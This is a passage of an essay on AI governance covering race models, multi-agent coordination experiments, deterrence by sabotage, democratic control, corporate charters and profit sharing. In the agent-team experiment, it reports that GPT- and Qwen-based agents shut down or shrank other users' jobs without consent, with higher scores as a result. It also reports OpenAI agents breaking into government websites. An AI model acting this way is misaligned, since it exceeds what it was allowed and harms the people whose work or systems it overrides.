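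It is reasonable to suspect a safety pause of being a cartel, because competitors who agree to produce less can usually charge more, and an outsider would have trouble telling the two apart. But the race models suggest that companies deciding separately can end up at a pace that is bad even for them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation. Gan notes that American guidance lets officials weigh the benefits of joint research and common standards against the harm to competition, and suggests distinguishing limits on research from agreements about prices or output. An exemption could cover only limits on research and expire after a fixed period, which would make it less useful to a cartel.

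The commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 covers audits but doesn't limit how fast their companies develop AI. In Gan's model, companies that have to spend more on safety respond by developing AI faster. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of compute therefore lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also limited the companies' speed, the chance would fall to 4%.

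### When separate AI agents share a resource

Independent actors can also get poor results without racing if they fail to coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this with AI agents in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings. In each scenario, users with their own goals had to share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. A single agent serving all the users did better in every setting than a team in which each user had a separate agent. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, in teams whose agents could message one another.

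| Setting | One agent for everyone | Separate agents | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% of the best possible result | 30% | A lead agent with no jobs of its own |
| Queue for a software release | 92% of the best possible result | 81% | Telling agents which jobs mattered most and which to drop (97%) |
| Urgent clinic appointments | 84% of cases handled successfully | 71% | Stricter instructions about booking (95%) |
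| Group orders and bookings | Honoured a user's special request about twice as often | About half as often | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

With the shared budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, someone almost always messaged the agent placing the order about the special request, but the agent often ordered before seeing the message. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when agents couldn't message each other and relied on shared notes.

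The results suggest that giving everyone an AI agent could waste shared resources unless the agents have some rules for working together. They also suggest that modest rules can be enough, since in some settings teams of agents with the right instructions did better than the single agent, and each user still had a separate agent.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether one organisation should control AI for a society. Its single agent knew what everyone wanted and had no interests of its own. Opponents of concentrated control doubt that a real ruler or company would be like that. The simulations also ended too soon to test whether anyone could correct or replace a bad coordinator. The scores leave out consent, which matters in a society. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and runs in which this happened usually scored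 higher.

Another experiment suggests that a group can coordinate better when its members are less alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using the Sol model completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs when each agent's instructions included a different number, 6.00 when they included no number, and 5.12 when they all included the same number. Independent AI agents built on one model may therefore need some deliberate variety to share resources well.

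### One project or several

The race models seem to support merging AI developers into one project. With µ = 1 and e = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 50% risk for two teams but none for one, because a single team has no competitor. Suppose three American companies are within weeks of each other and their nearest foreign rival is six months behind. None of the three can delay for long without falling behind the others, but a merged project could spend several months on safety and still be ahead of the foreign rival.

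A single project might also be easier to guard. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of losing their secrets to a spy, there is a 27% chance that at least one will. A merged project would be safer against theft if its own risk was below 27%. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a successful thief could take everything at once.

Rose Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, which Forethought published in 2024, finds the overall case unclear but tentatively opposes centralising Western AGI development, mainly because it would concentrate power. It could also alarm China and make the international race worse. A single project's mistakes would be harder to notice. If its leaders wrongly decided that a model was safe, no rival would have a similar model to prove them wrong.

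Companies may be able to gain much of the extra time for safety without merging. Gan's common rule limits how fast companies go but leaves them separate, so customers can still leave and rivals can find faults. Inspectors would have to check that nobody cheated, which is easier with three companies than with thirty. A common rule seems a better first choice than a single project, at least while the companies' secrets can be protected and foreign rivals aren't close enough to overtake them.

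A project owned by several countries would reduce the danger that one government abuses it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) suggests a less equal arrangement. Intelsat was founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, which gave it a reason to join, and a later treaty capped any member's share at 40%. The leading member of an AI project could gain much more power than satellites gave the United States, and it might refuse such a cap.

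### Balance of power and the threat of sabotage

No government has authority over the most powerful states, so they mostly check one another. States often arm themselves or form alliances against one that threatens to dominate, as European powers did against Napoleon. This doesn't always work. The Chinese state of Qin conquered the last of its major rivals in 221 BC, after they had repeatedly failed to stay united against it. Rivals also need time to arm or form alliances, and a sudden lead in AI might not leave them enough.

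*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose a state values dominating the world through AI at 1, a safe future in which both sides show restraint at 0.8, and a catastrophe at 0. If the other side holds back, racing is worthwhile only if its risk of catastrophe is below 20%. Above that, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that self-interest can lead two states to accept a ban on superintelligence, though probably less often if more states can build it.

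Trust is hard to establish during an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that relies on threats instead of trust, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, perhaps by secretly corrupting a model's training or, as a last resort, bombing a data centre.

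Other states would have a reason to act against a rival's AI project whether or not it went well, because the rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI powers are already in this situation, but that it would take care to keep it stable. They recommend making clear in advance how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

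Detection is a serious weakness of deterrence between states. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states could miss a dangerous project or see one that isn't there. If one large AI project in twenty were a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies identified 90% of these but raised false alarms about 10% of the others, only about a third of their alarms would be real. Satellites can spot a data centre, but software that suddenly makes its chips far more productive would be much harder to detect.

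Sabotage could also start a war. A state whose data centres were bombed might retaliate against the attacker's data centres or military targets, and several of the states involved have nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are less likely to escalate, but they may only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

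Advanced AI may give states more reason to attack first than nuclear weapons do. A country hit by a nuclear first strike can often still retaliate with missiles hidden on submarines, so its rival gains little by striking first. But a state that waits until AI gives its rival overwhelming power may no longer be able to respond. It therefore has a reason to attack early, on weak evidence, and its rival has a reason to hide and protect its data centres. Iraq, for example, expanded its nuclear weapons effort in secret after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981.

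The threat of sabotage may still make leaders hesitate before trying to dominate the world and could give them a reason to negotiate. Open inspections would be a safer basis for restraint, because each side would have to guess less about what the other was building. Fudenberg and Koh think their model, in which visible progress makes restraint easier, might also apply to the United States and China. In October 2026, however, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

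## Democratic control of AI

Rival states can restrain a government that has powerful AI, but that government's own citizens are the most exposed to its power. Democratic control of AI means that the people subject to decisions about AI can, as political equals, change those decisions and replace whoever makes them. They must still be able to do so after the next election, so a vote to give up that power permanently would not count as democratic control.

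### What makes control democratic

Companies often use "democratising AI" to mean making it cheap. About a billion people use OpenAI's models, but that doesn't give them a vote on the models' values. Public ownership and public consultation come closer to democratic control, though neither is enough.

Suppose a ministry owns a country's only AI laboratory. The president can dismiss the laboratory's director at will, and a secrecy law keeps parliament from seeing its budget or its models' instructions. Citizens nominally own the laboratory, but they can influence it only by voting for a president every few years, on many other issues at once, without knowing what the laboratory has done. Giving parliament access to its records and a say in who runs it would increase citizens' influence, but selling it to a private company would not.

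Suppose a company asks its 50 million users how its model should behave. Most want shorter answers, and most want the company to stop using their conversations to sell advertising. The company shortens the answers but keeps using the conversations. Its users have influence only when doing what they want costs the company nothing. People who don't use the product have no influence, even if an employer or a court uses it to make decisions about them.

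The hardest case for democratic control is a popular leader. Suppose she wins a fair election with 58% of the vote, replaces the judges who rule against her, and installs AI systems in the tax office to investigate her critics, all with majority support. Voters could have stopped her in the first year. By the fourth, opposition parties can't raise money without being audited, and no independent court is left to hear their complaints. She may still be popular, but voters have lost control because they couldn't remove her if they changed their minds.

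### Laws, regulators and courts

Unlike consultation, law can bind a company that disagrees with it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or almost $2 billion for a company with annual sales of $65 billion. But the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not start enforcing these duties until August 2026.

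Regulators also need to know what AI systems are doing. Görgen recounts that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the American securities regulator in mid-2026. An independent laboratory, Transluce, discovered the intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed. OpenAI learned in August that another agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. A legal deadline might have shortened that delay, but a company can't report intrusions it hasn't noticed, so inspectors need access of their own.

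Legislatures and courts could use AI to check on AI. Boaz Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI would make an excellent monitor, because an agency can't hide wrongdoing from it by producing too many documents to read. Officials can also erase its memory afterwards, so it could see more classified material than any human inspector.

Made-up numbers illustrate how much an AI monitor could help committee staff find unlawful decisions. Suppose an agency makes a million automated decisions a year and 1,000 of them are unlawful. Staff who read 1,000 decisions at random will find one unlawful decision on average. An AI monitor that catches 80% of the unlawful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones would flag 10,790, of which 800 are unlawful. Staff who read 1,000 of the flagged decisions at random would find about 74 unlawful ones.

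A legislature's AI monitor is not independent if the legislature rents it from a company it is supposed to oversee or gets it from the executive. If the monitor were corrupted, it could miss the cases that matter most. Legislatures would need their own technical staff to test the monitor. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment that might have done this work, but closed it in 1995.

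A public AI laboratory could give courts and legislatures another supplier of AI, provided no single official controlled it. The US Federal Reserve is one possible template. Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years, and a president normally fills two seats in four years. Staggered terms would protect a laboratory only if the president couldn't dismiss its governors at will, and American presidents have fought in court for wider power to dismiss officials.

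### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, usually to match the population in age, sex, region and education. Members don't have to please donors or win an election. They hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends, deliberate in small groups, and vote on recommendations.

A fairly small, randomly chosen assembly usually has the same majority view as the country, unless the country is closely divided. If 60% of a population supports a policy, a random group of 99 people has a 98% chance of containing a majority in favour. At 55% support the chance is 84%, and at 51% it is only 58%. An assembly is therefore a poor substitute for a referendum on a close question, although its members learn things that most voters don't have time to learn.

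Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. The convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. The two assemblies worked in similar ways, but in Ireland voters made the final decision.

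An assembly could sensibly decide whether police may use AI to identify protesters, or how much delay is worth accepting for safety, but it would be a bad way to check a model for hidden loyalties. An assembly on AI whose conclusions went automatically to a parliamentary vote would have much more influence than one that only advised a company.

### Asking the public what a model should value

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting the public write a model's principles, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online platform that sorts people into groups by how they vote. The organisers then favoured statements that had support in every group. Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares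 together:

score = a₁ × a₂

If 95% of one group and 45% of an equally large second group agree with a statement, it scores 0.43. If 70% of each group agree with another statement, it scores 0.49 and ranks higher, even though the same number of people support each statement.

About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. Researchers trained a small model on each. People who compared the models found them about equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine kinds of social group. This suggests that public input needn't make a model worse. But the exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

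Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different use of AI, as a mediator, in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, reported in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it. Members preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

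56% is a fairly modest advantage, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The AI's speed matters more, since it could mediate for thousands of groups at once. But whoever controls the mediator could tilt its drafts slightly towards one side, and each group would see only the drafts written for it.

Later trials have involved more people without giving them more power. In early 2025, almost 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on ideas for its future, and AI tools summarised the results. Participants were self-selected, and local officials were free to ignore their views. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of asking over 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. Their judgments mostly agreed with its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI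 decided which of their criticisms to accept and changed the Spec accordingly. In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI to interview about 80,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears, and it published a summary in March 2026.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) repeats the charge that such exercises are little more than "market research", because the companies decide what to do with the answers. It also objects that they ask people how to adjust the technology but not whether to build it. Both criticisms of these exercises are fair. A company could address the first by promising beforehand to adopt whatever a representative group decides within stated limits. Only a legislature could address the second, because if one company stopped building, it would leave the decision to its rivals.

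### What a company charter can do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The public can't enforce this duty, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over it. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders.

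The trust is meant to fill this gap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes it as an independent body of trustees who have no financial interest and elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company of their own. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, so the other shareholders combined can't outvote it.

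According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree, their share of the vote follows the public shareholders' votes. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company.

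Four founders can choose three directors, and a majority of the five trustees can probably choose the rest, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. This divides power between two small groups and keeps it away from suppliers who might want to pressure the company. But the trustees appoint their own successors, for one-year terms they can renew without limit, and users, workers in other industries and voters have no say.

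It is also unclear how much the trust could do against the founders' wishes. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the filing, tries to work out how shareholders might dissolve the trust, but the trust's agreement wasn't public at the time.

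OpenAI's history shows how formal powers can fail in practice. In November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it clearly had the right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft. Within five days Altman had returned, and most of the board left. Such a board still provides some check, but the employees who defeated it stood to gain from a coming share sale and weren't representing the public.

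### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026, a company's rules for the use of its AI conflicted with the demands of an elected government. Anthropic let the US Department of War use Claude but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

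Anthropic sued twice, with opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge argued that the law doesn't treat a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as that sort of risk. The August ruling was still in effect after the September decision.

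Both sides have a democratic case. Voters chose the president who appointed Hegseth, while nobody elected Anthropic, and a private company that could decide which wars a country fights would be an alarming concentration of power. But "any lawful use" leaves a great deal to the executive when, as Barak points out, lawmakers wrote the surveillance laws before AI could do this work. A government can leave its critics free by buying from someone else, but punishing a supplier for criticising it discourages other suppliers from refusing. Congress could have settled the underlying question of whether the military may use AI for either purpose, but it did not, so the courts had to rule on procurement law and free speech instead.

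### Promises, bills and what binds

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which AI executives made at the White House in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), relies on the companies to police themselves. It calls for internal controls, a team to prevent intrusions, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The text leaves open the possibility that these steps will become law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the industry.

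OpenAI's Model Spec is also voluntary. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on 29 October that the company had reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within what is left. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new version, the Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) states.

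Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It raises the question that Lovely says companies never put to the public. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar now considers a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but to enact a ban they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

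British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" among G20 countries in November. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

| Arrangement | Who can change it | Whom it legally binds in December 2026 |
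|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust and founders' share | Founders, trustees, shareholders and employees, depending on the matter | Anthropic's directors and shareholders |
| Claude's constitution | Anthropic | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI | Nobody |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude | The department, Congress or the courts | The department and its contractors |
| White House commitment | Its signatories | Nobody |
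| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress | Nobody unless it becomes law |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that join | Nobody, since it is only a proposal |
| EU AI Act | The EU's legislature | Companies that offer AI in the EU |

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models on published documents about how the models should behave, so a sentence in one of them can change millions of conversations. Customers, journalists and regulators can also compare a company's conduct with what it published. But these documents are not binding, and a company can rewrite its own whenever the text becomes inconvenient.

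### Should an AI refuse to help a power grab?

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have historically needed, and to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the person is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts or voters can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

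Barak, who works at OpenAI, also wants to prevent concentrated power but thinks relying on a model's character to do so is "doomed to fail". A model on a classified network has only the information its users give it, so it may not be able to recognise a coup, whereas a human official can go home, talk to the neighbours and read the news. Armies also want systems that follow predictable rules, and will press companies for versions that refuse less. Barak thinks it would be undemocratic for companies to build an "AI Snowden" that decides for itself to leak secrets. He would focus instead on oversight by legislatures, courts, the press and the public.

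The two positions are closer than they seem. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to refuse openly, and for now it rules out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd takes much less power than one who arrests the president. If the model is wrong to refuse, the damage is also limited, because a person can usually do the job instead, although that may not be true in the middle of a battle.

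Barak's worry about context is harder to answer. A plotter could divide the work into small tasks that look innocent, or describe a seizure of parliament as a rescue. The constitution also covers only general-access Claude models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The models a coup would need most might therefore not refuse to help.

But oversight can fail too, often for the same reason that a coup is possible. A president who has replaced the judges and silenced the legislature has removed the overseers Barak relies on. AI systems' refusal to help could then be the only check left. If, for example, oversight stopped 80% of coup attempts and refusal stopped half of the rest, one attempt in ten would succeed, compared with one in five under oversight alone. Refusal would help less if the person plotting the coup also controlled how the AI systems were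 trained.

The more serious objection to refusal is that a few employees of one company currently decide what Claude treats as illegitimate. A legislature could instead pass a law with a short list of acts that no government AI may assist, such as cancelling an election or detaining legislators, and require independent tests of every military model. That would be a narrow form of law-following AI. Models that refused these acts would be following a democratic decision, and Barak's overseers could check that they still refused.

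### When the government is the danger

Government control of AI also concentrates power, and governments already have police and armies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told CBS in September that he feared a lone government abusing AI as much as a lone company. He would prefer joint oversight by several elected governments, which he thinks would take years. Lovely replies that Amodei also expects extremely powerful AI very soon, so this plan leaves the companies in charge during the most important years.

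Both concerns are reasonable, and dividing power within a government partly addresses both. One body could license models, another could buy them for the army, a third could audit both, and courts could hear complaints from people harmed by any of them. This is slower than giving the job to one agency, but an official who wanted to abuse AI would need help from people appointed by somebody else. Rozenshtein's worry that AI frees presidents from depending on human officials is a reason to keep these bodies' staff and models separate from the president's.

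Voters may also choose badly. A classic result by the Marquis de Condorcet shows when a large electorate can choose better than its individual members. Suppose each voter independently has a 51% chance of picking the better of two policies. A majority of 1,001 such voters picks it 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 picks it 98% of the time. If each voter has only a 49% chance, those chances fall to 26% and 2%. So if something makes each voter slightly less accurate, a very reliable electorate can become very unreliable.

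AI can push voters in this way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The effect would probably be smaller in an election, because the participants were paid to talk to a chatbot about politics and most voters could close the chat. Condorcet's result also depends on voters judging independently. If everyone asks the same assistant, the majority may be little more likely to be right than the assistant is.

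These are good reasons to give voters several sources of advice and to protect an independent press, but weaker reasons to give voters less power, because the people who would decide instead can also be misled and are harder to replace. Sen's account of famine suggests that elections work better against visible disasters than against slow harms. Automation may make even visible disasters harder to correct if people can no longer strike to defend their votes.

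### Handing decisions to AI

People may be tempted to let a wiser machine decide if voters are slow and officials are self-interested. Citing anonymous sources, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also quotes Amodei saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over", but Amodei has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, publicly rejected any "handover" of society to AI.

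*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even where an autocracy would be more efficient. He distinguished an AI that governs people from one that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Sam Altman of OpenAI had earlier called a gradual handover of control to AI a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build, which is a fair challenge to every company developing advanced AI, including Anthropic.

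The distinction between delegating tasks to AI and delegating government to it is useful, but delegating enough tasks can amount to delegating government. Kulveit and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which elections continue but politicians depend on AI to write and interpret the laws.

People who argue for giving AI more control usually cite self-driving cars, which show what good evidence would look like. About 1.2 Americans die in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven. By a common rule of thumb, if a self-driving fleet drove 250 million miles without a death, that would show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers. A large fleet can drive that far fairly quickly, everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better, and a city that changes its mind can ban the cars.

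Decisions about war are much harder to test this way. Suppose there have been 20 serious nuclear crises, and an AI handles simulations of all of them well. Even if the simulations were perfectly realistic, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, and nobody could test it in enough real crises to find out. Governments may still have to delegate some decisions to AI, such as when missiles arrive faster than people can respond, but they could agree to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

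According to EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo objects to a permanent handover because people who gave up oversight would have no way to know whether the system was still serving them, and they would be deciding for generations who had no vote. A temporary handover is less troubling if people keep the skills to take over again and it ends on a set date unless they renew it.

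In a 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that a future economy might let AI systems distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps on the basis of human values. Two honest people can disagree about whether a nurse deserves more than an inventor, and neither tests nor accident statistics can settle such questions. Those who received the least would want to be able to vote out whoever was responsible.

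## Sharing the benefits of AI

People who disagree about who should control AI may still agree to share its profits. In June 2026, President Trump said that public stakes in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of the largest companies' stock for the public. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also supported ways to spread AI wealth. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing profits as one of several things people mean by democratising the technology. People can receive income from AI, own part of the companies, have access to the models or have a say in decisions, and each is possible without the others.

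### Well paid by owners nobody can remove

Suppose three companies run nearly the whole economy with AI and pay every resident $40,000 a year. Residents can't remove the owners through elections, outvote them as shareholders or manage without their machines. When a river floods, most families can use their savings to rebuild within months, so the payments have made the country better at absorbing shocks. Then the companies' waterworks begin to leave a slow-acting poison in the water. Residents who notice can complain, and considerate owners might fix it. If the owners don't believe them, residents can do very little, because the country, though comfortable, has lost most of its ability to correct errors.

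Income can help people correct errors if nobody can take it away from them for criticizing. A nurse who could live for a year without her wages can risk her job by reporting her hospital, and residents could pool their money to pay for a newspaper or a lawsuit. A $40,000 payment therefore adds much more to resilience if everyone is paid by a fixed formula than if the owners can stop one person's payments. Access to a capable model would help residents find out what was wrong with the water, but it would not make the companies fix it. Shared ownership would help residents get it fixed only if their shares carried enough votes.

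Giving everyone a comfortable life may become very cheap. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines a slightly generous person who ends up owning 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them, enough to give everyone alive about ten solar systems. Bostrom gives several reasons not to count on this. Even if it happened, the recipients would have no say over how the other 99.9% was used.

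### What a public stake would pay

Each person's yearly payment is the public's share of that year's AI profit divided by the number of people. A 20% share of $1 trillion is $200 billion. That is about $590 for each of 340 million Americans, or $24 for each of 8.2 billion people on Earth.

| Yearly AI profit | Public's 20% share | Per US resident | Per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $200 billion | $590 | $24 |
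| $5 trillion | $1 trillion | $2,900 | $120 |
| $20 trillion | $4 trillion | $11,800 | $490 |

The $590 would help, but it is only about two weeks' pay at the federal minimum wage. The $11,800 would make a real difference, but it would require profits equal to about a sixth of current world output. The table's figures are also based on the companies paying out all their profit. Growing companies usually reinvest much of it, and paying out only half would halve each payment.

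### The Windfall Clause and founders' pledges

A company can promise to share huge profits before it has any. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any profit that is very large compared with the world economy. A company would owe nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in a year when the world produces $268 trillion. In trillions of dollars, it owes

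0.01 × (2.68 − 0.268) + 0.2 × (5 − 2.68) ≈ 0.488

or just under 10% of its profit.

Such a promise costs little while the profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that much by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate an expected cost of about $650 million in present value, around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They think American law would allow the promise because its expected cost is low when the company makes it, and courts judge a company's decision by what its directors could expect at the time.

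The clause is designed for a world in which one or two companies earn nearly all the profits from AI, and it would collect very little at the profit levels in the table's first row. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company that earned $1 trillion would owe $8.8 billion, or about $1 per person on Earth. Ten companies that earned $100 billion each would owe nothing, because each would be below the 0.1% threshold.

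O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the money. They want the distributors to be accountable and legitimate, and developers to feel comfortable signing, but these aims could conflict. They worry that a company could avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting, such as booking its profit in a firm that never signed. They also expect the payments to make unrest less likely. Less unrest would help a society absorb a sudden loss of jobs, but unrest is also one way for people to make owners change what they are doing.

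Founders can also pledge their own money. Amodei and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. Gifts this large could fund a lot of medical research, but the donors choose the causes. The founders' power at Anthropic comes mainly from a special voting share, so the gifts wouldn't reduce it.

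### Taxes on profits, capital and computing

Governments can tax companies without their consent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests funding a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. In January he had warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good version of such a tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 also calls for higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, though OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as "early and exploratory".

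A legislature could tax computing instead of profit, since a company can shift profit to another country on paper more easily than it can move a data centre. Some people have suggested taxing every token that a model processes. At 10 cents per million tokens, a tax on the 40 trillion tokens that Fireworks handles each day would raise about $1.5 billion a year, or roughly $4 per American. The tax would more than double the price of a model that costs 7 cents per million tokens, but barely change the price of one that costs $20. A flat token tax would therefore fall hardest on cheap models, including many of the open ones that give customers an alternative to the leading companies.

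### Public wealth funds

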